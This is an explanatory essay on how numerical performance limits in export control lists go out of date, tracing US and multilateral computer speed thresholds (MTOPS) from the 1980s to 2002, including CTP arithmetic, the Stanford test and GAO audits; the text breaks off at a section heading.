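# How performance limits in export control lists go out of date

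## What a control list is and why its numbers age

An export control list is an official list of goods, software and technology that nobody may send out of a country without a government licence. It covers weapons and also what governments call dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. These include the faster or more precise versions of many civilian products, such as computers, lasers, machine tools, batteries and encryption software. Lists often use a numerical limit to separate the versions that matter to an army from those that don't. For example, a computer may need a licence only if it exceeds a certain speed.

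The number then stays the same until someone changes it, while the technology keeps advancing. Since the Cold War, governments have had to revise these limits repeatedly for computers, encryption and, lately, AI chips, sometimes within about a year of setting them.

### Licences and list entries

A licence is permission for a particular export. Under guidelines that the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) published for its most sensitive items, an application includes the item's description, quantity, value and performance, as well as the buyer, the end user and the intended use. Officials can refuse a licence or attach conditions, such as a promise not to re-export, but they approve most applications. Putting an item on the list therefore lets a government review a sale before it happens, but does not by itself ban the sale.

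The entries hardly ever name products, since a company could then get its camera off the list by renaming it. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) gives the example of infrared cameras, which appear on the EU's list as imaging cameras with a particular kind of sensor that responds to wavelengths from 8,000 to 14,000 nanometres. The company first decides whether its camera matches that description, then a licensing officer does, and then perhaps a customs officer.

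For military goods, a general test such as "specially designed for military use" is usually enough. Dual-use goods can't be identified by a military purpose, so their entries contain many measurements.

### CoCom, Wassenaar and the US list

Most of these measurements come from international negotiation. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies negotiated in CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, over what to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. Evans dates its founding to 1950; other accounts give 1949. CoCom worked out of the US embassy in Paris and never published its lists. It also reviewed individual sales, so a French company that wanted to sell a controlled computer to China needed approval from CoCom as well as from France.

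CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, and its 17 members agreed to keep using its lists until they had a successor. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996. It is much weaker than CoCom and leaves every licence decision to the member concerned. It has 42 members according to its *About Us* page, including Russia but not China. The members share the same lists and may add items when they copy them into national law. By general understanding they may not leave any items out, although Evans notes that Russia and Ukraine treat the dual-use list as a reference list only.

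In the United States, the national version for dual-use goods is the Commerce Control List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies it. The list contains the Wassenaar entries and controls that the US has adopted on its own.

### Who can change a number

To change a Wassenaar number, a member state must submit a proposal, usually in early March. The form has thirteen sections, including a technical justification and a statement on foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get the same thing from countries outside the arrangement. Members handle about 60 proposals a year on average. Their technical experts negotiate over the summer and autumn, and the plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, approves the remaining proposals in December. Every decision needs consensus, so a single state can block a change. According to Evans, an unspoken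 rule requires sponsors to withdraw and rewrite a proposal that hasn't been approved after three years.

Changes that members agree have no effect on exporters until each state issues its own rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) added the changes of December 2011 to the US list on 2 July 2012, seven months later. The most recent round has been slower in Europe. Members agreed changes in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, and the European Commission updated the EU list in September 2026, with two months of scrutiny still to come, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported. Britain's regulations were due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to the government notice reposted as Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). For computers in the 1990s, Evans puts the time from proposal to national law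 at around two years, in which a computer's performance was likely to double, so delegates had to guess how powerful the computers on the market would be when their limit became law.

Governments can bypass this process. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute, describes how Russia vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar lists, and a growing number of states and the EU then adopted those controls anyway. The United States can act even faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on AI chips, was written to take effect on the day of publication in November, with 60 days for public comment afterwards. But when a country acts alone, suppliers in other countries may not be under the same limit.

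### What the number stands in for

A government might fear that a foreign laboratory will use a fast computer to design a better warhead. Nobody at a border can measure that danger, so officials measure the computer's speed in operations per second. Speed is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger the rule is meant to address. Similarly, the length of an encryption key (40 bits in a well-known US limit of the 1990s) stood in for how hard a message would be for an intelligence agency to read.

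A computer's speed is only a loose proxy for the danger it poses. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out that simulating a nuclear explosion also takes computer codes and data that come partly from real tests, which few countries have. A country that does have the data can use the same computer to replace some tests and help hide the progress of its programme. A fast computer isn't essential for designing a bomb, either, since the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. The danger of a given computer therefore depends a great deal on who owns it, which the licensing officer has to judge because no speed limit can settle it.

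Control lists use numbers largely because the alternatives are harder to administer. One of Wassenaar's criteria for listing a dual-use item is "the ability to make a clear and objective specification". Its drafting guidelines recommend parameters that industry already knows, and advise against controls that treat an item differently depending on its use. With a number, an exporter can often check a data sheet and know before signing a contract whether the sale needs a licence. Officials in different countries should also reach the same answer.

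Evans is rightly sceptical of the word "objective". A sensor's response at 8,000 nanometres is a physical fact, but experts whose governments had industries to protect negotiated the decision to start the control there. The more exact an entry is, the more often somebody has to update it, and a very exact one can start to show readers how to build the item.

### Six ways a threshold ages

A threshold is the value at which a rule begins to apply. It can go out of date in at least six ways, and more than one can affect the same threshold.

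1. Ordinary products reach it. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, by McLoughlin and Fergusson's figures. (MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, was the official measure at the time.) In the early 1990s, 195 MTOPS had been enough to count as a supercomputer.
2. Foreign suppliers offer the same thing. If the buyer can get an equal machine from a country that does not apply the control, a refusal loses the exporter a sale and denies the buyer very little. US computer makers pressed this argument on Congress for years.
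3. Buyers join small items into a big one. This is aggregation. A buyer who cannot get one fast computer links many slower ones, none of which needs a licence. Once computers all over the world could work together over a network, Evans writes, the idea of controlling the hardware was nearly dead.
4. New designs break the measure. CoCom tried to define a powerful computer by its processing power, by the structure of its memory and by the way its parts connected, and computer makers kept coming up with architectures that the definition did not fit. Here the number may be perfectly sensible and still attached to the wrong property.
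5. Makers design products to sit just under it. Anyone can read a published limit, including the engineers whose products it covers. The US chip company Nvidia did this with AI chips for China after 2022.
6. Better methods achieve the feared result with less. The hardware stays as it was and the software improves, until a computer well below the limit does what used to take one above it. Nothing on the data sheet changes, so this may be the hardest kind of ageing for a licensing office to notice.

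### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

An outdated threshold leads officials to require licences for harmless items or lets dangerous items leave without one. Officials require unnecessary licences when ordinary products improve enough to exceed the limit. Dangerous items escape control when buyers combine several products that are each below the limit, when manufacturers design products to fit under it, or when better methods let users do more with less capable products. A new design can cause either mistake, depending on whether the old formula overrates or underrates it. When foreign suppliers offer the same item, it may be as dangerous as ever, but the licence no longer keeps it from anyone.

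An invented example shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose a government fears one weapons calculation, which today needs a computer of speed 100 (in arbitrary units), so it requires a licence to export computers of speed 100 or above. Office computers run at speed 10 today and double in speed every two years. Meanwhile, programmers improve the calculation, so the speed it needs halves every four years.

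| Year | Office computer | Speed the calculation takes | Limits that would separate the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | above 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 71 | above 20, up to 71 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | above 40, up to 50 |
| 6 | 80 | 35 | none |
| 8 | 160 | 25 | none |

If officials leave the limit unchanged, then by year 2 companies can export a computer of speed 80 without a licence although it is fast enough for the calculation, which counts as a miss. Shortly before year 7, office computers pass 100 and companies start needing licences for ordinary machines, while the misses continue. Raising the limit would relieve the companies but let out more of the machines the government worries about, and lowering it would do the reverse. The two columns cross after about four and a half years, and from then on no limit can separate office computers from weapons computers, however quickly officials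 revise it.

Delay makes this worse. Delegates who see office computers at 80 in year 6 might propose a limit of 160, which looks generous. If the process takes two years, the new limit takes effect in year 8, just as office computers reach 160.

(Real dangers don't come with an exact required speed, which is a good part of why governments argue about these numbers in the first place.)

Different groups also push to correct the two mistakes. Evans found that proposals to remove an item often start with companies caught by the control, while proposals to add one often come from defence ministries. Controls on harmless goods don't always get attention sooner, even though a company knows at once when it loses a sale and nobody complains about a machine that left legally. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the equivalent body for nuclear goods, reviewed its lists between 2010 and 2013, its members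 removed very little from control, preferring to deal with commercial worries when they decided on licences.

Governments can still control some items that the list misses. In 2003, Wassenaar members agreed to require authorisation for unlisted dual-use items if the destination is under an arms embargo and the authorities tell the exporter that the items may be for military use. This works only if the authorities find out about the sale in time.

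### When a changed number is only maintenance

Revision is part of the system's design, so a revised entry is not necessarily a failed one. Wassenaar's founding text, in a copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, provides for regular review of the lists "to reflect technological developments and experience". Members also occasionally attach an expiry date to a single entry when they need new wording at once and have not had time to think through its effects. Three entries had expiry dates in 2012.

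The US rule of July 2012 changed limits for different reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised the limit for rechargeable battery cells from 250 to 300 watt-hours per kilogram because batteries had improved. It also changed a positioning accuracy for machine tools from 6 microns to 4.5, but this restated the old limit to fit a new edition of the international standard for measuring accuracy and was not a policy decision. Several other machine-tool figures also fell by a quarter, from 4 microns to 3 and from 30 to 22.5.

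A third change seems more like an overdue correction. BIS deleted the entry for one type of machine that deposits thin films on chips, because the machines were widely available, their uses were overwhelmingly civilian, and no other type of deposition machine had ever been controlled.

The number of revisions is therefore of little use. It is more useful to know whether a change came before or after the mistakes, and whether officials could just change the number or had to replace the measure itself. CoCom had to replace its measure for computers several times in the 1980s.

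## Computer speed limits up to 1995

When the American company Cray Research began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s, they were easy to control. Johnston (1998) explains in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the machines were large, few in number, and dependent on long-term support from the maker, so a foreign laboratory could hardly buy one in secret and keep it running.

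At first, the rules depended little on speed. Until the mid-1980s the United States required approval for nearly every computer going to a communist country, and CoCom's lists were broad too. Approval often depended on politics. *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), reports that President Ford's administration let Control Data sell Cyber computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, while the Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled several big sales, partly because of the invasion of Afghanistan.

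Personal computers made this unworkable because factories around the world were making millions of them. In January 1985 the US Commerce Department stopped controlling the first of them, including IBM's PC-XT. Officials then had to decide what separated ordinary computers from supercomputers.

### From a list of names to 1,500 MTOPS

The United States was the only source of very fast computers until Japanese companies entered the market in the early 1980s. In 1984 the US and Japanese governments agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly. For seven years they relied mainly on a list that named the ten or so fastest computers. They added controls on new models that exceeded 100 Mflops (millions of floating-point operations per second). Scientific programs mostly use floating-point arithmetic.

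Approved sales came with safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance or software that recorded the computer's activity. India's weather bureau received a Cray X-MP in 1986 on terms that kept the country's scientists from using it. Indian institutes, frustrated by the terms and prices, began building their own computers from chips that anyone could buy. In 1992 they introduced one with a peak speed of 1,500 Mflops.

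The two governments never published the terms of their agreement, and American manufacturers suspected that Japan enforced them less strictly. They lobbied for a public definition of a supercomputer, and Congress required one in 1988. That December, the Commerce Department first proposed 160 Mflops, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a computer from 1976. Manufacturers thought this was too low, and in January 1990 the department instead proposed three limits (100, 150 and 300 Mflops) for different levels of safeguards. Neither proposal became final.

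In June 1990 CoCom switched to composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in MTOPS. CTP also counts whole-number arithmetic and can rate a cheap desktop on the same scale as a Cray. A year later the United States and Japan dropped their list of names and defined a supercomputer as any machine of 195 MTOPS or more. The US published the definition in February 1992.

The special safeguards applied to computers above 195 MTOPS, but the ordinary licence requirement started at 12.5 MTOPS. HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) compared that level to an Intel 486 chip running at 33 megahertz, which an enthusiast could buy in a home computer for about $1,000.

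The higher limit didn't last long either. By early 1993 the rules were treating makers of workstations, which are powerful desktop computers for engineers, as supercomputer companies. When the new president, Bill Clinton, visited Silicon Graphics, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company was already building workstations above it. In September 1993 the administration announced that it would raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS, the figure industry lobbyists had asked for during six weeks of meetings.

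The administration still needed Japan's agreement, and in December the two governments settled on 1,500. Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the office now called BIS, put that figure into force on 24 February 1994 and added that the United States "continues to seek" 2,000. Japan was the only other party, so it presumably refused to go higher, though the rule doesn't give its reasons. (Johnston's history has 2,000 as the new definition, but that was only the announced figure.)

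American companies argued that foreign competitors could sell what they could not. Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, an undated opinion piece from a group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, disputed this. It argued that Japan was the only other serious producer, that its controls were as strict as the American ones, and that its machines competed only with the slowest American models. It also quoted a State Department memo that proposed ending the agreement unless Japan accepted a suitable limit. The memo may belong to a later round of talks, but it shows how awkward the arrangement had become for Washington. The joint limit kept the two countries' controls aligned, but neither country could correct an outdated number alone without breaking the agreement.

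### How to calculate CTP

The calculation started with the "computing element", typically one arithmetic unit inside a processor. A processor could contain several, and an exporter had to rate each one separately before combining the ratings.

**Step 1** is to calculate the element's effective rate, R, from *t*, the time in microseconds that it needs for one operation. For floating-point arithmetic, R is 1/*t*, where *t* is the time for addition or multiplication, whichever is faster. For an element that handles only whole numbers, R is 1/(3*t*), so each operation counts a third as much as a floating-point one. If the element completes several identical operations in one clock cycle, *t* is the cycle time divided by the number of operations.

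**Step 2: the word length.** An operation on long numbers does more work than one on short numbers, so the exporter multiplies R by a factor L that depends on the word length WL, in bits:

L = 1/3 + WL/96

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The element's theoretical performance, TP, is R × L.

**Step 3: adding the elements.** The fastest element counts in full and the others at a discount, because processors working together lose time to coordination:

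CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

If the elements share a memory, every C is 0.75. That figure appears both in Wassenaar Arrangement's *Computers*, the shared list of December 1998, and in *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US list from 2001. If they don't share memory, the discount grows with the number of elements:

| Element, in order of speed | Coefficient C |
|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 |
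| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 |
| 65th to 256th | 0.45 |
| Beyond the 256th | 0.30 |

Connections slower than 20 megabytes per second generally reduce C further. With fast connections, a computer made of 300 elements of 100 MTOPS each would score 14,305 MTOPS, less than half the sum of the elements' ratings.

For example, the processors in the Cray C90, a leading supercomputer of the early 1990s, ran at 240 million cycles per second on 64-bit numbers, and each arithmetic unit could deliver two results per cycle. A floating-point unit therefore has an R of 480 and a whole-number unit an R of 160. L is 1, so TP equals R.

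| Unit in one C90 processor | TP | Coefficient | Contribution (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point adder | 480 | 1 | 480 |
| Floating-point multiplier | 480 | 0.75 | 360 |
| Reciprocal unit, used for division | 480 | 0.75 | 360 |
| Whole-number adder | 160 | 0.75 | 120 |
| Logic unit | 160 | 0.75 | 120 |
| **Total** | | | **1,440** |

Goodman and colleagues give the one-processor C90 a CTP of 1,437, which is very close to the total in the table. The choice of units in the table is a reconstruction, and Cray's worksheet may have divided the processor differently. A second processor would add 0.75 × 1,760, or 1,320 MTOPS, for a total of 2,760. Under the 1994 definition, a one-processor C90 was therefore just below the supercomputer threshold, and a two-processor C90 was well above it.

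By design, CTP depends only on the hardware, so two machines with the same CTP may perform very differently on a real problem because of differences in software and in how fast data moves between processors. Goodman and colleagues thought a difference of tens of percentage points in CTP could disappear once programmers tuned their code.

The third step also had a gap. Under the 1994 rule, exporters could not combine computers that communicated over a local network or through connections made by software, so fifty workstations on an office network had no joint CTP.

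### The Stanford test for a defensible limit

In early 1995 the US government wanted to review the limit in time for new talks with Japan, and the Commerce Department paid for the study by Goodman and colleagues. They had about three months. Rather than haggle over a number, they asked what has to be true for any such number to make sense, and arrived at three premises:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need a very fast computer, and without one nobody can solve them, or only in a badly degraded form.
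2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on these problems.
3. Fast computers have features that allow governments to control them.

The control has no purpose if either of the first two premises is false, and it doesn't work if the third is false. Goodman and colleagues thought all three had held during the Cold War and turned them into a test for the 1990s. A defensible limit has to be higher than the speed governments can no longer control and lower than the speed the feared applications need. There may be no such number, as in the earlier example of office and weapons computers.

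For the lower bound, they used the speed of the fastest computer that had become uncontrollable or the fastest one that countries of concern already had, whichever was higher. They admitted that "uncontrollable" is partly a matter of judgement. A machine is harder to track if it is small and cheap, if dealers sell it rather than the maker, and if thousands are in use. Companies' estimates of when they would lose track ranged from about 200 units to several thousand. Machines that buyers can easily upgrade are also harder to control. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor version of its PowerChallenge for $128,000 and the full 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A customer could buy the small version and later add processor boards without help, so the maker might know where each machine was but not how fast it had become.

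Second-hand sales make computers even harder to track, so the forecasts assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships. This made short-term forecasting fairly easy, because the machines that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were already on sale in 1995.

The upper bound was harder to find. They asked people who worked on military applications for the smallest computer that would do the job, then looked up its CTP. They used this minimum because engineers usually work on computers much faster than they need. The F-22 fighter, for example, could be designed on something less powerful than a supercomputer, so a control on supercomputers would not stop another country from doing similar work. The minimum also tends to fall as methods improve.

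Their estimates left some room for a limit, but not for long:

| Date | Speed already beyond control (MTOPS) | Where the feared applications stood |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000 to 5,000 | One group began at about 7,000, another at about 10,000 |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | About 7,500 | The start of the first group would be out of reach of controls |
| Before 2000 | More than 16,000 | The start of both groups would be out of reach |

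The first group was research and weapons development. The second was military operations, including detailed weather forecasts, battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles. New and more demanding applications might appear above the line and keep the control useful for longer. But Goodman and colleagues suspected that most national security applications could already run on uncontrollable computers, or would be able to by the end of the decade.

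By this test, the limit in force was far too low. Sixteen months after the US raised it to 1,500 MTOPS, computers about three times that fast could not be controlled. A limit of 2,000 MTOPS, which Japan had not accepted, would also have been too low.

The study also attributes the old limit's failure less to foreign suppliers, the reason companies had stressed, than to American companies selling machines with supercomputer speeds through ordinary dealers. Russia, China and India were all trying to build fast computers by joining many processors together, but Western workstation makers had adopted the same technique and overtaken them. The fastest machines a foreign buyer could easily get were therefore mostly Western, many of them American.

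Goodman and colleagues left networks of workstations out when they set the lower bound, although including them might have raised it further. Nobody could control these networks, and on many problems a cluster of up to about 16 workstations could match a more tightly built machine. However, networks of the time moved data 10 to 100 times more slowly than the connections inside a supercomputer, so clusters did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but poorly on weather prediction. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, a joint paper by American and Russian specialists, pointed out that tens or hundreds of powerful processors also fit into a suitcase. But Intel had spent hundreds of working years on the software that made its own parallel computers usable, and a smuggler of loose chips would not have that software. These were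 reasonable grounds for leaving clusters out in 1995, though they depended on networks staying slow and software staying scarce.

Goodman and colleagues left the government to choose a limit within the permitted range. A cautious government could set it just above the lower bound and control everything it can. It could also set the limit just below the next group of applications, which would allow more sales without giving up control of anything that matters. Or it could weigh control against sales, and perhaps give up control of a few applications if many customers want computers of that speed. Whatever the choice, Goodman and colleagues wanted a review at least every twelve months, because in their experience officials put reviews off until the pressure from industry became too great to ignore.

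### The Cox Committee's criticism

The study helped persuade the Clinton administration to relax the controls again in January 1996, when it also sorted countries into tiers. This study and others behind the change drew criticism, which *High Performance Computers* recorded in 1999. It was a chapter in the Cox Committee's report to the US House of Representatives on how China had obtained American technology. Critics found flaws in the studies' methods and too little evidence for their conclusions. They also complained that the government had changed the rules without knowing enough about how countries of concern would use the computers.

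Goodman and colleagues had already conceded much of this in 1995. They wrote that they had not had time to review applications comprehensively, that hard data on what those applications needed was inadequate and often missing, and that some errors must remain. They asked for better data and a longer study.

The upper bound is hard to pin down, even in the committee's own chapter. It reports that computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS are useful for two-dimensional models of a nuclear explosion, while a full three-dimensional model takes a million MTOPS or more. Which model a country needs depends on how much test data it has, how far it is changing a proven design and how much uncertainty it will tolerate. Many programs will also run on a slower machine if the user accepts less detail or a longer wait. Such an application may have no single minimum speed, only a range over which the results get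 gradually worse as speed falls.

That is a serious problem for the test, but it gives little support to stricter limits. If a Chinese weapons designer could do useful work at 2,000 MTOPS, the danger began well below the level that governments could still control in 1995. A lower limit would have covered more of the dangerous computers on paper without keeping them out of China. To defend a lower limit, the critics would have had to show that the study's lower bound was also wrong, and that bound rested on firmer evidence, such as prices, sales channels and the number of machines in use.

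The Stanford group published a second study in 1998. The Cox Committee quotes a study from that year, evidently the same one, on how hard it still was to find out what countries of concern were doing with fast computers. Analysts didn't know whether those countries used the same methods as the United States or had found cleverer ones that needed less computing power.

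## Computer speed limits from 1996 to 2005

Until January 1996, the United States defined a supercomputer by a single number. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) dropped the term "supercomputer" and sorted every country into one of four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What exporters could sell without a licence in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia | Computers of any speed |
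| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa, most of Latin America | Up to 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | No high-performance computers |

Computers above 2,000 MTOPS formally stayed on the control list, but exporters could sell them up to each tier's limit under a standing permission, later called a licence exception. Nearly all the debate over the next six years was about Tier 3.

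Officials chose 7,000 MTOPS because they expected computers of that speed to be widely available on world markets within two years. They also thought that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more had a significant number of strategic uses. The limit passed the Stanford test at first, but the Stanford group's forecast implied that it would fail in late 1996 or 1997. Officials meant the policy to last 18 to 24 months, but they left the limit unchanged for three and a half years.

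With two limits for Tier 3, exporters also had to know which buyers were military. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe two cases in which this went wrong. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a weapons research institute of the Chinese army, which sent it back that November. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov reportedly got 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, after the United States had refused several sales for nuclear work. Washington wanted those computers back but, after two years of talks, settled for Russia moving them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

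### The duty to justify each rise

In November 1997 Congress tightened the rules through the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, a yearly defence law. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before they sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State had ten days to object, and a single objection meant that the exporter needed a licence. In effect, the civilian limit of 7,000 now held only if nobody objected. The act also required checks on the computers after delivery. (McLoughlin and Fergusson call the act partly a response to the Cox Committee, but the House only set up that committee in 1998.)

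The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but first had to send Congress a report and wait 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries already offered computers between the old and new levels, all the significant military uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on US security. By 2002 the wait was down to 60 days.

These requirements resemble the Stanford test because they cover both what governments can still control and what a foreign army could do with the machines. But Congress didn't say how the findings should affect the decision, so a President could report a serious military use and raise the limit anyway.

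### From 7,000 to 190,000

The limits for Tier 3 changed as follows:

| Announced | In force | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 1995 | 22 January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 3 August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 23 January 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| 1 February 2000 | 10 March 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500 |
| 1 February 2000 | 14 August 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
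| 3 August 2000 | 13 October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 10 January 2001 | 19 January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2 January 2002 | 3 March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Military buyers waited longer for the first two rises because officials tied the military limit to the notification level, which could change only after the 180 days. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) states that computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less were already too common to control, but officials had to keep the military limit at 2,000 until the following January. Nine days after the 6,500 limit took effect, the President announced the next rise, to 12,500. The rule in the Federal Register (2000), the US government's official journal, set 14 August as the start of that limit, but by then the President had already announced a rise to 28,000.

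The separate military limit ended in October 2000. It was based on a judgement that computers with eight processors were harder to get, or to assemble from parts, than computers with four. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), this was no longer true, because suitable processors, circuit boards and operating systems were on sale worldwide. Exports to known nuclear, chemical, biological and missile projects still needed a licence.

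The rise to 85,000 came into force on President Clinton's last full day in office. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) also merged Tier 2 into Tier 1, which removed the speed limit for Tier 2 countries. The final rise, to 190,000, appears in the Federal Register (2002).

Until February 1994, a supercomputer was defined as a machine of 195 MTOPS or more. The Tier 3 limit reached 190,000 MTOPS in March 2002, which is 974 times as high. That is almost exactly ten doublings in eight years, or one every ten months. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of rule. About half of the doublings also came in the two steps of 1994 and 1996, when officials were correcting a number that had been far too low.

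From January 1996 to March 2002, the civilian limit doubled about every 15 months on average, roughly in step with ordinary computers. A home computer with a 486 chip rated about 12.5 MTOPS in 1993, and most new desktops rated 6,000 to 12,000 in 2004, a doubling every 13 to 15 months. But officials raised the civilian limit very unevenly. They left it unchanged for three and a half years, then raised it 27-fold in 31 months. The military limit rose 95-fold in just over two years.

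### Ordinary machines at the limit

*Export Controls* (2000), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, shows the arithmetic behind the 28,000 figure. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A personal computer with that processor was therefore faster than any computer a Chinese military buyer could have got without a licence at the start of that year.

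The computer industry expected a processor rated at 6,100 MTOPS that autumn, and a computer with four of them would rate about 24,000. It expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001. The administration set the limit slightly above that rating. A limit chosen this way will soon be out of date, because it only has to exceed the ratings of products that companies plan to sell within about six months.

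By 2004, some ordinary desktops were fast enough that the 1996 limits would have required a licence to export them to any buyer in China. Under the limit of 190,000 MTOPS, they were far too slow to need one. But sixteen desktops rated at 12,000 MTOPS each have a combined rating of 192,000 by simple addition, and no exporter needed a licence for any of them.

In January 2003, McLoughlin and Fergusson report, the government also stopped requiring licences for most exports of general-purpose processors, which by then went into mobile phones as well as computers. The need for a licence now depended more on the buyer and the purpose than on the chip's speed. Exporters still needed licences for countries that the US listed as supporting terrorism, and for military users and uses in countries such as China and Russia.

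### Clusters above the limit

In 1995 the Stanford group left clusters of ordinary computers out of its lower bound because networks were slow and software was scarce, but neither was still true by 2000.

In May 1999, a technical committee advising the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, confirmed the figure in February 2000. By the time GAO published its audit that December, the Tier 3 limit was 28,000 MTOPS, so a buyer could build a cluster two and a half times as fast as the limit without a licence. GAO concluded that the control was ineffective. Its report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Another Indian facility, which the US government had blacklisted over weapons concerns, was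 advertising a new design based on clusters of workstations.

Livermore's analysts thought that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". They found that networking added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers. The necessary system software was widely available, and computer science departments around the world taught students to program clusters.

Clusters, however, performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, stressed that running a cluster was harder than building one. A laboratory may have hundreds of problems waiting for time on the machine, and somebody has to schedule them and move the data in and out. Computer companies supplied software for this with their large machines, but the owner of a home-made cluster had to do the work by hand, although Livermore pointed out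 that India and China had plenty of cheap skilled labour. Some problems also can't be split into pieces that run side by side, and some battlefield tasks need answers faster than a cluster can produce them.

The 70,000 figure may also overstate the cluster's speed. GAO warned against multiplying one machine's MTOPS by the number of machines in a cluster, because the machines lose time handing out tasks and exchanging results. The audit doesn't show how the advisers arrived at 70,000. If they added up the machines' ratings, the cluster would have been slower on many problems than a single computer with the same rating. The gap between 28,000 and 70,000 seems very unlikely to disappear entirely on problems that are easy to divide among machines, but it could on others.

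### The trouble with MTOPS

Government and industry experts told the auditors that MTOPS was outdated and invalid even for single computers. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast data moved inside the machine. In December 1997 a group of officials, company representatives and academics had still thought it good enough for a single processor, although they had found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two and expected the error to grow.

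The auditors collected twelve ideas for replacing the measure or changing the system. Nobody had properly assessed them, and most did nothing about clusters. Among them were these:

- **Count the processors.** Exporters might need a licence for a computer with eight or more. The limit wouldn't have to change each time chips got faster, but experts couldn't agree on what counts as one processor.
- **Run a standard test program.** The result would vary with the operating system, and designers could find ways around the test.
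- **Tie the limit to a ranking.** Two universities published a list of the world's 500 fastest computers twice a year. If a licence were necessary only for computers fast enough to make the list, the limit would rise by itself.
- **Wait for sales at home.** A company could export a model freely once it had sold perhaps 100 or 500 of them in the United States. One official objected that this had nothing to do with national security.
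- **Rate each computer at its maximum.** A machine with one processor and room for four would count as having four. Buyers could still link several machines after delivery.
- **Control the network equipment.** Factories in many countries already made it, and it was fairly cheap.
- **Raise the limit to what clusters could do.** Livermore put this at 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS.

A month after the audit, the government raised the limit to 85,000, a little above the performance of the best known clusters. The new limit removed the inconsistency for a while, whether or not officials had clusters in mind.

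### Missing evidence about military uses

GAO also found that the President had not given Congress the justification that the 1998 act required. The report of August 2000 mentioned 22 military applications. The second Stanford study, which the Defense Department was using as its source, listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and 47 of them ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000. These were the speeds that the new limit released to civilian buyers. (The study warned that an application didn't necessarily need a computer as fast as the one it ran on.)

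The report did not discuss how any particular application might affect US security. It said that most Tier 2 and Tier 3 countries had little experience with such work. Defense officials based this claim on the Stanford study too. However, Goodman and his colleagues had asked the US security agencies which countries could do such work and got few answers.

GAO had already found in 1998 that nobody assessed the effects on national security before the 1996 relaxation, and it recommended that the Defense Department do so. By December 2000 the department still had not. The Departments of Commerce and Defense largely accepted the audit's findings on clusters and MTOPS, but they said the expert panel GAO proposed was unnecessary because they were already studying similar issues. GAO asked for documents on these studies and received none.

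Without that assessment, the government had no upper bound for the limit. It knew roughly which computers it could no longer control, so it kept raising the limit to match them. It could not tell whether it was giving up anything important each time.

### The forecast behind 190,000

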